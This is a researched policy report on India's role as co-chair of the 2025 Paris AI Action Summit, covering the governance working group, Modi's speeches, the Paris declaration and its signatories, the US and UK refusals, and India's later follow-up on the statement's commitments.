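# India at the Paris AI Action Summit: co-chairing, signing the declaration and hosting the next summit

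## How India came to co-chair the Paris summit, and what it did there

The AI Action Summit brought heads of government, company executives, researchers and campaigners to the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France hosted the meeting and India co-chaired it. It was the third in a series of international AI summits, and India offered to host the fourth before the meeting closed.

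Britain held the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. India was one of 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to the summit's declaration, published by the UK government as the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which they saw as having the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study these risks together and develop policies in proportion to them.

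The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, which Australia's Department of Industry reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on safety science. India joined neither of these, but a day later it joined the Ministerial Statement with 26 other countries and the EU. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for instance when it could help someone make a biological weapon or evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

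These texts and the Paris statement are all non-binding declarations. A government that signs one endorses shared aims but takes on no legal duty and faces no penalty if it does nothing.

The summits' subject widened between Bletchley and Paris. Ministers in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the focus on safety. France then called its meeting an "action summit" instead of using Britain's term, "safety summit". The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives: wide access to safe and reliable AI, a lighter environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. The dangers of advanced models became one part of one of the five work tracks, "trust in AI".

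### From invitee to co-chair

India had been active in international AI policy for some time before the summit. *PM Modi at AI Summit 2025*, an article from the New Delhi defence think tank IDSA, recounts that India was a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that promotes responsible uses of AI, and hosted its summit in December 2023. That year India also held the presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, and made fair access to AI one of its themes. In *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser claims that India played a "pivotal role" in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

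When GPAI ministers met in Delhi in mid-2024, the French envoy Montchalin called the meeting a follow-up to India's G20 year. ThePrint reported that she traced it to a conversation between President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Narendra Modi at the G20 in September 2023, and that she said France would invite India to its own summit.

France and India announced that they would share the chair only weeks before the summit. On 12 December 2024 the French presidency told reporters that India was among the 90 countries it had invited, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *India very important country; invited for AI Action Summit* (2024). The presidency said it was working "very closely" with India on the preparations but, in ANI's account, did not mention a shared chair. On 15 January 2025 Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, announced after a cabinet meeting that India would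 co-chair, according to Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). India's foreign ministry confirmed on 24 January, seventeen days before the summit, that Macron had invited Modi to share the chair. "We have accepted the invitation," its spokesman Randhir Jaiswal said, in ANI's *MEA confirms PM Modi's participation at AI Summit in France* (2025).

France gave more than one reason for wanting India as co-chair. In December the presidency cited the country's potential "to make a concrete impact on people's lives". In January Macron told French ambassadors that he wanted a dialogue "with all powers on AI", and named the United States, China, India and the Gulf states. An article on the website of the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI) gives a more strategic explanation: France and the EU were seeking closer technology ties with New Delhi while their relations with Beijing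 were fraught and those with Washington disrupted. In the same article, Sylvia Malinbaum, IFRI's head of research on India, cited a taste for "independence and strategic autonomy" that Macron and Modi share.

Indian officials talked about other countries' needs as well as India's. On 7 February, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri said India wanted AI applications to be safe, humane and responsible (Lokmat Times, *PM Modi to co-chair AI Summit, address CEOs Forum*, 2025). StratNews Global reported from the same briefing that he also said the summit should prevent a digital divide. Two days later, Sanjeev Singla, the ambassador in Paris, promised to speak for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (ANI, *India would bring concerns from global south in AI action summit*, 2025). Misri also called cooperation with France on AI "only natural" because the two countries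 already worked together on space, defence and nuclear power (ETV Bharat, *AI Action Summit adds yet another aspect to growing India-France strategic partnership*).

### What a co-chair controlled

As co-chair, India had a place in the preparations and on the platform, but it did not control the summit's organisation. The French organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes a team that had worked for almost a year under Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy. Five thematic envoys, all appointed by Macron, led the five working groups. A secretariat ran the logistics and communications, and the French foreign ministry coordinated the other ministries. The EU helped to organise the two main days through one of its funding programmes.

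India belonged to all five of the summit's working groups and co-chaired the one on global governance. It also sat on the steering committee, which had representatives from about 40 countries and international institutions and met five times to give the groups general direction. The groups had been meeting since the summer of 2024, so Indian officials were at work well before Chappaz announced that India would co-chair the summit. By then, however, France had settled the summit's name, dates, themes and most of the guest list.

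Both governments described this division of labour in their joint statement of 12 February, published on the Indian prime minister's website (PMIndia, 2025). They wrote that France and India had co-chaired the summit and that Modi congratulated Macron on "France's successful organization" of it. India can fairly claim a share in the governance group's work and in the tone of the leaders' session, but there is much less reason to credit or blame it for the design of the event.

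### The working group on AI governance

Abhishek Singh and Henri Verdier co-chaired the governance group. Singh came from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the country's AI policy, and also headed the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to fund computing power, datasets, models and skills. Verdier was France's ambassador for digital affairs and Macron's envoy for this track.

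The French organisers complained that governments, companies and international bodies had launched many AI initiatives in parallel. They counted only seven countries, including France, that took part in all the major ones, and 119 that took part in none. They wanted a consensus on a global framework "with and for all parties", but they ruled out a single new body to run it.

Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a copy of which is on the website Asians in Tech, reports that over seven months they brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. That makes 52 members, whereas the organisers had referred to 70 partners in their press kit. From the outset, the group took "governance" to cover much more than regulation, including codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, shared good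 practice and open standards.

Its main product was a map of what AI governance has to deal with. The members first set down five established principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

These are the headings of the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, almost word for word. The group added calls for attention to linguistic and cultural diversity, the structure of the AI market and "democratic access" to AI resources. It also asked governments to anticipate social effects such as changes in work. Singh and Verdier used the slogan "Code is law, infrastructure is politics" to summarise the group's view that public infrastructure, open standards and the spread of skills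 matter as much as texts and commitments.

That last point resembles India's own programme. For years Indian officials have promoted digital public infrastructure, meaning shared state-backed systems, such as India's identity and payment networks, on which others can build services. Singh and Verdier do not record which member proposed what, and French officials also like open standards, so the resemblance suggests Indian influence but does not establish it.

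The group reached no conclusion on the harder questions. One was the interoperability of standards and policies, such as whether a developer that satisfies one country's rules could expect recognition from another. Another was how far international arrangements should give way to national or regional preferences. Any framework meant to change a government's conduct would have to resolve both. Singh and Verdier then added their own view, the boldest in the document, that the variety of issues called for "the design of an AI governance system", but they conceded that the group had not properly debated the matter.

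The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, called *AI Governance Framework*, but kept it private. The organisations behind the initiatives had supplied the descriptions, and the rapporteurs, who drew up the review, felt they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check them. They therefore shared it only with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement of September 2024 on digital cooperation. Their caution is understandable, but they could have published the review with a warning about where the descriptions came from. This would have given the 119 countries outside every major initiative a guide to what existed.

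The output was modest compared with the aim of a consensus on a framework. It consisted of an agreed list of topics and a method, which was to agree on needs before designing institutions. Singh and Verdier called their conclusions provisional and asked future summits to build on them.

### Two roundtables

Indian and French officials also met at two ninety-minute policy roundtables. Singh co-chaired the first with Marc Lamy, the French consul general in Bengaluru, at the city's Indian Institute of Science on 25 January 2025. Verdier and Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry chaired the second at Sciences Po, a Paris university, on the first evening of the summit. It was a "track 1.5" meeting, in which officials talk with outside experts.

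The planners of the first session had hoped to align the two countries' positions on a unified global framework, but the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser reported a looser exchange. Indian participants argued for a "techno-legal" approach, which relies on technical design as well as law to secure compliance, and for treating AI as a form of digital public infrastructure. Participants disagreed about national AI models. Some welcomed them as a route to autonomy, while others feared they would fragment the field. Participants also noted that no mechanism exists to arbitrate disputes over cross-border data, a problem closely related to the interoperability question that the working group had failed to resolve.

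### Modi's two speeches

Macron invited Modi, as co-chair, to open the leaders' session on 11 February, according to the Indian government's account on PMIndia. In the official text of his address, also on PMIndia, Modi began by saying that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if asked to draw someone writing with the left hand, it will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. The example shows listeners with no technical knowledge how a model reproduces imbalances in its training data. The same mechanism works against languages and peoples that the data under-represent.

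Modi then moved from bias to governance. He said AI was spreading at unprecedented speed and countries depended on one another for it, so they needed "collective global efforts" to set standards, address risks and build trust. He argued that governance also means promoting innovation and ensuring access, above all in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. On this view, a country that lacks the resources to use AI suffers from a failure of governance, just as a country harmed by AI does. KrASIA's *Modi calls for AI governance and standards at Paris AI summit* likened his remarks on innovation to French and EU positions.

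As remedies, he proposed pooling resources and talent, building datasets free of bias, and developing open-source systems, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. Open source, he said, would "enhance trust and transparency". He raised concerns about cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes, and asked for technology to be rooted in "local ecosystems". He did not say who would pay for the pooled resources or how a country would join.

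Modi was optimistic about jobs. He said that loss of work is the most feared effect of AI, but that history shows technology changes the nature of work and does not abolish it, so governments should invest in training. A few minutes earlier he had said that AI is "very different from other technology milestones in human history", and he did not reconcile the two claims. If AI differs that much in scale and speed, the record of earlier machines is weaker evidence about how it will affect employment.

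He was more careful about energy. He said AI's demand for power would require green electricity, and cited the International Solar Alliance, a joint venture of India and France. Models should also become smaller and need less data, he argued, observing that the human brain composes poetry and designs spaceships on less power than most lightbulbs use. Efficiency matters more than clean power for countries short of computing power, because a smaller model is cheaper to run whatever the source of the electricity.

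Then he presented India as the example, saying it had built digital public infrastructure for more than 1.4 billion people at very low cost and had opened up digital commerce. The same approach was the basis of its national AI programme, which offers start-ups and researchers affordable computing power through a public-private partnership. He added that India was building its own large language model to suit its diversity and was ready to share what it had learned.

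Modi raised the worry that had brought governments to Bletchley Park only at the end of his speech. "Some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans," he said, and answered that no one but humans holds the key to the human future. He was giving humans responsibility for that future, but he didn't say what they should do to stay in control of it. He also didn't mention the risk thresholds that India's minister and 26 others had hoped would be worked out in time for the summit.

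His closing remarks, also on PMIndia, were only a few sentences long. He said the participants had shown "unity in vision and unity in purpose", although that same day US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at the summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. He promised full support for two French-led initiatives, a foundation for public interest AI and a body on sustainable AI, and offered to host the next summit. He also asked for the Global Partnership on AI to be "truly global in nature", with more room for the Global South. This was his most specific remark that day about an existing institution, and India was well placed to pursue the request as a founding member.

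### Amber Sinha's criticism

In *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press, the law and technology writer Amber Sinha (2025) called the opening address "extremely generic" and complained that even the Indian press had barely examined India's role as co-host. More seriously, Sinha argued that France had shifted the summit's focus from safety to innovation, which suited an Indian government with a "lackadaisical approach" to regulating AI, even in health care and facial recognition. In Sinha's view, talk of access and investment would let India avoid questions about weak legal protections at home. Sinha added that Modi's government treats international gatherings as prestige projects and had used its G20 year to advertise its digital infrastructure.

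The first complaint is mostly right. Modi's opening address contains no sum of money, no deadline and no commitment that anyone could later check. IDSA's sympathetic article does not show otherwise. It credits Modi with highlighting AI's effects on manufacturing, a sector the official text does not mention, and with claiming that India has the largest AI talent base in the world, when he had said "one of the world's largest". The article has firmer evidence in a bilateral declaration on AI, a planned Indo-French centre for digital sciences and places for Indian start-ups at the Paris incubator Station F. Those are real agreements, but India could have made them with France without co-chairing the summit.

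However, Sinha's article omits governance, the theme of the working group India co-chaired, when it describes India's activity in the preparatory groups and lists their other four themes. Singh signed a document that includes human rights, privacy and accountability among the basic principles, warns of a "race to the bottom" and calls for a strong global framework. An official who wanted only to change the subject from regulation would have had little reason to sign it. Indian participants at the roundtables also discussed a proposed AI safety institute. India did not invent its emphasis on access for the summit, since it had pressed the same theme at the G20 in 2023, before there was a French agenda to exploit.

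Yet the same documents give Sinha's argument about regulation some support. Under Singh and Verdier's definition, voluntary commitments and codes of conduct are enough to count as governance. The planners of the Bengaluru roundtable listed "demonstrable self-regulation" among their goals. A government with few binding rules on AI could accept all of this without changing a law, and so could France or any other member, which is probably part of why they agreed. Sinha's claim that the turn to innovation suited India, at least, is hard to dispute. Modi did not mention facial recognition in either speech, and he brought up medical AI only to praise it.

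## The Paris statement: what India signed and why two allies refused

The French presidency published the Paris statement on 11 February 2025 under the title *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It has six numbered paragraphs. India appears in it three times: in the heading as co-chair, in the list of signatories, and in a footnote naming the founders of a new platform for public interest AI.

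### What the six paragraphs contain

A footnote to the title limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so it does not cover armed forces or weapons. The signatories say earlier summits followed the same practice.

In the opening paragraph, which is mostly context, the signatories call the rapid development of AI a "major paradigm shift", insist that countries must own their transition strategies, and name science, open solutions and policy standards as their guiding principles. They favour open AI models, but only in compliance with each country's rules, so governments can still restrict them. In the second paragraph, they want AI to be ethical, safe and based on human rights, and they stress the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build their own capacity, which India had pressed for years.

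The third paragraph is the longest. After acknowledging work by the United Nations, the African Union, the OECD, the G7 and others, the signatories list six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- conditions in which innovation can thrive without a few firms dominating the market
- good effects on jobs and sustainable growth
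- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- closer international cooperation on governance

The signatories then turn to implementation, with one item each on public interest AI, energy and jobs. Public interest AI means data, tools and models built as shared goods rather than mainly for profit. The signatories report that "founding members have launched" a platform and incubator for it, and a footnote names nine: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the signatories in general agreed to launch the platform, but most of them only took note that others had launched it.

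The signatories note that they discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits, and they welcome an International Energy Agency observatory on the subject. They also "recognize the need" to know more about AI's effects on work and suggest a network of observatories, but do not say who would set it up or pay for it.

The statement's fourth paragraph covers governance. The signatories call for a "global reflection" on many subjects, including humanitarian law, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirm a commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact five months earlier.

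The fifth paragraph, three sentences long, is about safety. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments launched there. In the last sentence, the only one in the statement that begins with "We will", they say they will "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency.

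The sixth paragraph lists upcoming events where the signatories hope to follow up, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference. The list omits India's summit, although the Élysée announced it as the Paris meeting closed.

Most of the statement describes what happened in Paris or expresses a hope, and it contains few promises of action. Every signatory undertook to keep working on information integrity and transparency and to help start the two UN bodies. India and the other eight founders also took on responsibility for the platform. The signatories accepted no deadline or duty to report, and they did not assign a progress review to any of the events in the sixth paragraph. The only firm date came from outside the statement. Climate Action reported that Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, said the agency would open its observatory on 10 April.

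The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classes the statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. All 27 EU governments voted to approve it on 6 February, but Italy reserved its position on the public interest platform because too few details were available. India joined that platform as a founder. It may have known more than Italy did, but the published text gives no budget, legal form or list of projects.

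Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because of the lack of tangible results. They preferred to concentrate on the UN process and the Global Partnership on AI. This was awkward for India, which had just offered to host the next summit.

### What changed after 7 February

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to EU governments dated 7 February, contains a late draft of the statement. The final version is almost identical, but the organisers filled in the number of participating countries and added two footnotes. One lists the nine founders, and the other ties "multistakeholder dialogues" to an older UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society.

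They also replaced one sentence in the paragraph on governance. In the draft, participants declared that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they only take note of "efforts and discussions" in international forums where governments and others examine AI governance.

The group that India co-chaired with France mapped AI governance. The draft presented this mapping as joint work by the summit's participants, but the final text does not mention it. The change came after 27 governments had cleared the earlier wording. Reopening agreed text is inconvenient for diplomats, so the change probably mattered to someone.

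It is not known who that was, or why. A government wary of any common framework might have objected to the word "mapping", since a map of existing rules is a natural first step towards joining them up. But the co-chairs also had reason to be cautious, because they had kept their review of governance initiatives private and leaders would have been taking credit for a document that most of them could not read. India may have argued for keeping the sentence, accepted its removal or asked for it to be removed.

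The rest of the wording is also a poor measure of Indian influence. Digital divides, help for developing countries and linguistic diversity were Indian themes already present in the draft of 7 February, but they were also themes of France, African governments and the Global Digital Compact. Worldcrunch explained that diplomats usually negotiate such a text over weeks and leave only a few disputed passages in brackets for the leaders. Comparing the last two versions shows only that India's working group lost a line. Earlier drafts with each government's comments would show what India asked for.

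### How many signed

News outlets gave different totals for signatories, mainly because they used different lists. The Élysée's first English list, dated 11 February, numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so the correct count is 57. It also includes 15 organisations, such as the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* also gives 57 countries.

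The Élysée's French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), removes the duplicate entry for Estonia, adds Cambodia and keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. That makes 58 countries and 60 signatories. The Canadian prime minister's office released the same 60 names through CNW (2025) on 12 February. Journalists who wrote of "60 countries" were counting the two organisations as countries.

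The presidency had said that more governments might sign after the summit, and some evidently did. By 13 February, Climate Action listed 61 countries plus the two blocs, 63 in all. A copy published by the government of Iceland, which is on neither of the earlier lists, has the same total. India is on every list. By any of these counts, the statement had about twice as many backers as the Bletchley Declaration.

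### Why Britain refused

Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

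Both criticisms are accurate. The paragraph on governance contains no decision about who should govern what, and it became even vaguer when the organisers dropped the mapping sentence. National security does not appear in the statement. The limit to civil uses only partly excuses this omission, because criminals could use a civilian model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and ministers had discussed these dangers in Seoul.

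The criticisms were accurate, but they may not have been Britain's real reason for refusing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with in the statement. Britain had supported the declarations from earlier summits, which were also non-binding and left much of governance open. The Oxford institute attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

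Some evidence supports the official explanation. Britain joined the summit's coalition on sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, so it was not avoiding every French initiative or every mention of the environment. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as CSIS noted. A government making that change could well have been reluctant to sign a text that did not cover security. It could also have welcomed the chance to align with Washington. Both motives may have played a part, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

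### Why the United States refused

The United States did not immediately explain why it refused to sign, Reuters reported, and it seems not to have issued a formal explanation since. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and press accounts of the negotiations.

Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His four points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would pursue growth that favoured workers. He attacked two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data, and warned governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He did not mention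 the Paris statement in the fourteen minutes before his closing anecdote.

Vance's case against regulation does not explain the US refusal well. The statement imposes no regulation, and two of the signatories' concerns are close to his own. They want innovation to thrive, and they oppose market concentration, much as Vance warned against letting "massive players" dominate AI. In *Remarks at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Kratsios (2026), the head of the White House science office, later described Vance's aim in Paris as moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity". France had already made much of that shift when it designed the summit.

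Reports from the negotiations suggest instead that the objections were to the declaration's wording. The Times, in an article reposted by Storyfa, reported that the Americans had pushed to remove language about inclusive and ethical AI, sustainability and international frameworks. The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders’ declaration* (2025) also mentioned reported American concerns about "sustainable and inclusive AI". CSIS also listed multilateralism and diversity among the reported objections. None of these accounts names an official.

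The draft of 7 February and the final statement both contain every phrase the Americans reportedly disliked, which is consistent with the reports. If they were still asking for changes in the days between the two versions, the organisers turned them down. The statement was also, according to Worldcrunch, the first international document drafted since Donald Trump's return to office. Refusing to sign would show other governments early on what his administration would not accept. Washington most likely objected to the wording and the UN framework behind it, since the statement contained hardly any obligations.

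### India's position between Washington and Beijing

Vance was polite to India. He thanked Modi for co-hosting and said of AI and jobs, "I appreciate Prime Minister Modi's point". He said AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". This went further than Modi, who was optimistic about jobs but had also called for governments to invest in training. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported the exchange as praise from the vice president. Vance did not respond to the appeal for global governance that Modi had made minutes earlier.

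China signed the declaration. In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, published by the German broadcaster DW, Hallam (2025) wrote that France and India had secured Beijing's support, to the surprise of some observers. Hallam does not describe anything India did to obtain it. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so it may not have needed much persuasion to sign a milder text.

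Still, signing alongside China was delicate for India. Speaking yards from the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, Vance warned the audience that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". India and China both signed the declaration that day, and Modi left for Washington the next.

Signing was less risky for India than it looks. It created no joint project with China, which was not among the founders of the public interest platform, and it did not oblige India to do anything Washington had asked it to avoid. By refusing, India would have disowned a summit it co-chaired. The statement also suited New Delhi because it emphasized access for developing countries and deferred to national rules.

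Indian officials seem to have said nothing in public about the American and British refusals, and Modi did not mention them in his closing remarks. He had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since he was due to meet Trump two days later, but his silence does not prove that this was his motive.

The United States and Britain also declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. It is unclear whether India signed that declaration. Its signature on the Paris statement is not evidence either way, because the statement covers only civil uses of AI.

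### The complaint that Paris neglected safety

Other critics thought the signatories had agreed to too little. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. CSIS reported both reactions and explained that critics were disappointed because the most capable models had become much more powerful since Bletchley, and leaders had responded by talking about faster progress. The Indian magazine Down To Earth also reported, in *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration*, that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI risks.

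Four of the statement's six paragraphs refer to safety, so CSIS overstated the change when it wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the only risk the signatories say they will keep addressing is to information integrity, which includes problems such as deepfakes and disinformation. They don't mention loss of human control or AI's help with biological weapons, both prominent in Seoul.

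Before the summit, the organisers argued in the AI Action Summit press kit for AI that serves everyone, is governed inclusively and preserves national sovereignty. Macron came closer to answering the critics in his closing address. He said that AI needed rules because people would otherwise reject it as unreliable, and that "we need a trustworthy AI", as Hallam reported. The Oxford institute welcomed the change of emphasis from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work.

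That is a reasonable argument for widening the agenda, but it does not explain why governments dropped work they had already promised. The statement does not include the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had wanted ready by Paris, or mention what happened to them. India had helped set that task in May 2024 and co-chaired the summit where the results were due nine months later.

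## What India did about the promises in the statement

The Paris statement set no deadlines and did not require countries to report on their promises, so the evidence of what India did next comes from membership lists, conference programmes, transcripts and ministry releases.

This section applies the same test to every promise. India took action if it visibly contributed money, technical work, a rule or, where the promise was only to hold talks, a delegation. It took partial action if it signed up or announced a plan but made no visible contribution afterwards. In the remaining cases there is no public evidence of action, though officials may still have acted.

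### Public interest AI

India's place in Current AI, the foundation for public interest AI launched at the summit, was unclear from the first day. The Paris statement names India among the platform's nine founding members. India was also one of ten states that adopted a charter on public interest AI that day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. But the foundation's launch release, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), does not include India among its nine "country partners", which are the other eight founding members and Switzerland. India may have backed the idea before it settled terms with the foundation, or one of the lists may be wrong.

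There is no sign that India funded Current AI either. The foundation started with $400 million, and its core partners were the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic bodies. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) also named those four as the main charitable funders. Morocco, which was on the list, later signed a memorandum with Current AI and provided state funding, iAfrica reported. India does not appear to have announced a similar agreement, a secondment of staff or a seat on the board. A year after Paris, Abhishek Singh of MeitY still referred to the foundation's money as something "they have raised".

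India did contribute technical work. At a session on 20 February 2026 where Singh spoke, engineers from Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, showed a handheld device that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) transcribes the session. Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, called the device the foundation's "first collaborative build". Bhashini contributed speech and translation models covering at least 22 languages, and experience of running them at scale. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said its system handles about 15 million requests a day.

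The sample application is for people with impaired vision. The user takes a photograph and asks about it in, say, Hindi. One model turns the speech into text, a second translates the text into English, and a large language model answers the question using the photograph. The translation model then puts the answer into Hindi, and a last model reads it aloud. To fit the models on a small computer, Bhashini's engineers quantised them, which means storing their numbers at lower precision and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Shalindra Pal Singh, a general manager at Bhashini, said these models had lost no accuracy, but he gave no test results.

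Relying on English is a weakness because the speakers presented the device as a defence against AI that reduces the world to one or two cultures. A Hindi speaker can use it, but the model still composes its answers in English and probably reproduces assumptions from English text.

The engineers built the prototype in five or six weeks, early in 2026. Abhishek Singh said it came out of conversations with Martin Tisné, the chair of Current AI, after the announcement in Paris. Singh also announced a contest for developers to improve the device. Bdeir said Bhashini's prize money was about $110,000. The later call for entries, Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Vyoma Frugal AI Innovation Challenge*, offered up to ₹80 lakh (8 million rupees, or about $83,000), plus free developer kits for 20 teams, and set a deadline of 5 July 2026. The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa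 Impact launch VYOMA Innovation* reported that entrants could also propose new uses in fields such as education and agriculture.

This counts as action because Indian engineers helped build a working prototype, although it is small compared with a $400 million foundation and came a year after India endorsed the platform.

### Energy

In Paris, Modi promised full support for a "Council for Sustainable AI", apparently meaning the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched with two UN agencies. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser reported that India had joined the coalition, and the coalition's *Members & Supporters* list confirms this, with India among 14 government supporters. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition (2025) did not include India among the governments it named at the launch, so India may have joined too late for that list.

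Governments join the Coalition for Sustainable AI as supporters, and companies, research institutes and associations join as members, by endorsing a non-binding "shared vision", according to the coalition's *Join the Coalition*. A presentation from the Coalition for Sustainable AI (2026) describes an informal network with no legal form and no financial commitment. The organisers keep a directory of about 220 members, circulate opportunities, collect examples of good practice and hold events. None of the largest cloud companies had joined at the launch, and neither had OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators, suppliers and chip designers form coalition for sustainable AI*. The absent companies include several whose decisions matter most for AI's energy use.

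The strongest evidence that India did more than sign the statement is the Resilient AI Challenge, a contest to compress AI models so that they use less energy but stay accurate. The coalition describes the challenge as a key outcome of a working group at India's summit. It does not specify what India contributed, so the evidence supports only a finding of partial action on energy.

### Jobs

The signatories suggested a network of observatories, which now exists. *AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026), a report from the French research institute Inria, describes it as a voluntary platform where public observatories, companies and non-profit organisations compare evidence on AI and work. The OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, operate it. The ILO (2025) also names the French government as a co-leader.

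India's part in the network is hard to find. The network includes a group of research labs that study how workers and employers use AI. The group's five pioneer labs are in France, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Poland. Brazil's science ministry commissioned the Brazilian lab, so the group was open to a large developing country whose government wanted to join.

The network's supporters met in Paris on 11 February 2026, a year after the summit. Ministères Sociaux's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), the programme, lists India's ambassador, Sanjeev Singla, as an opening speaker with the French and Italian labour ministers. But the national speakers in the session on the observatories' findings came from Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and France. India may still belong to the network, since the organisers do not seem to have published a full list of members. The opening address, however, is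 a courtesy to the former co-chair and provides no evidence about Indian workers.

The V. V. Giri National Labour Institute, an autonomous body under India's labour ministry, could do the work. It prepared a presentation on AI and employment for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The presentation, *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on World of Work*, opens with Modi's remark in Paris about jobs. Indian researchers are studying the subject, but apparently not through the network that the signatories called for. There is no public record of India acting on that promise beyond the ambassador's appearance.

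### The UN bodies and the Global Partnership on AI

Both UN bodies that the signatories promised to help start now exist. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts, one of them from India, to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The Indian expert's appointment is weak evidence of what the Indian government did, because members serve in their personal capacity and the United Nations chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three of its agencies and offices.

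India's part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is easier to credit. Kirti Vardhan Singh, the minister of state for external affairs, led the Indian delegation at the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. He argued that AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shaping an AI future that is safe* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia provided the co-chairs, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026). India acted on the promise to start a conversation by sending a minister, although the promise was an easy one to keep.

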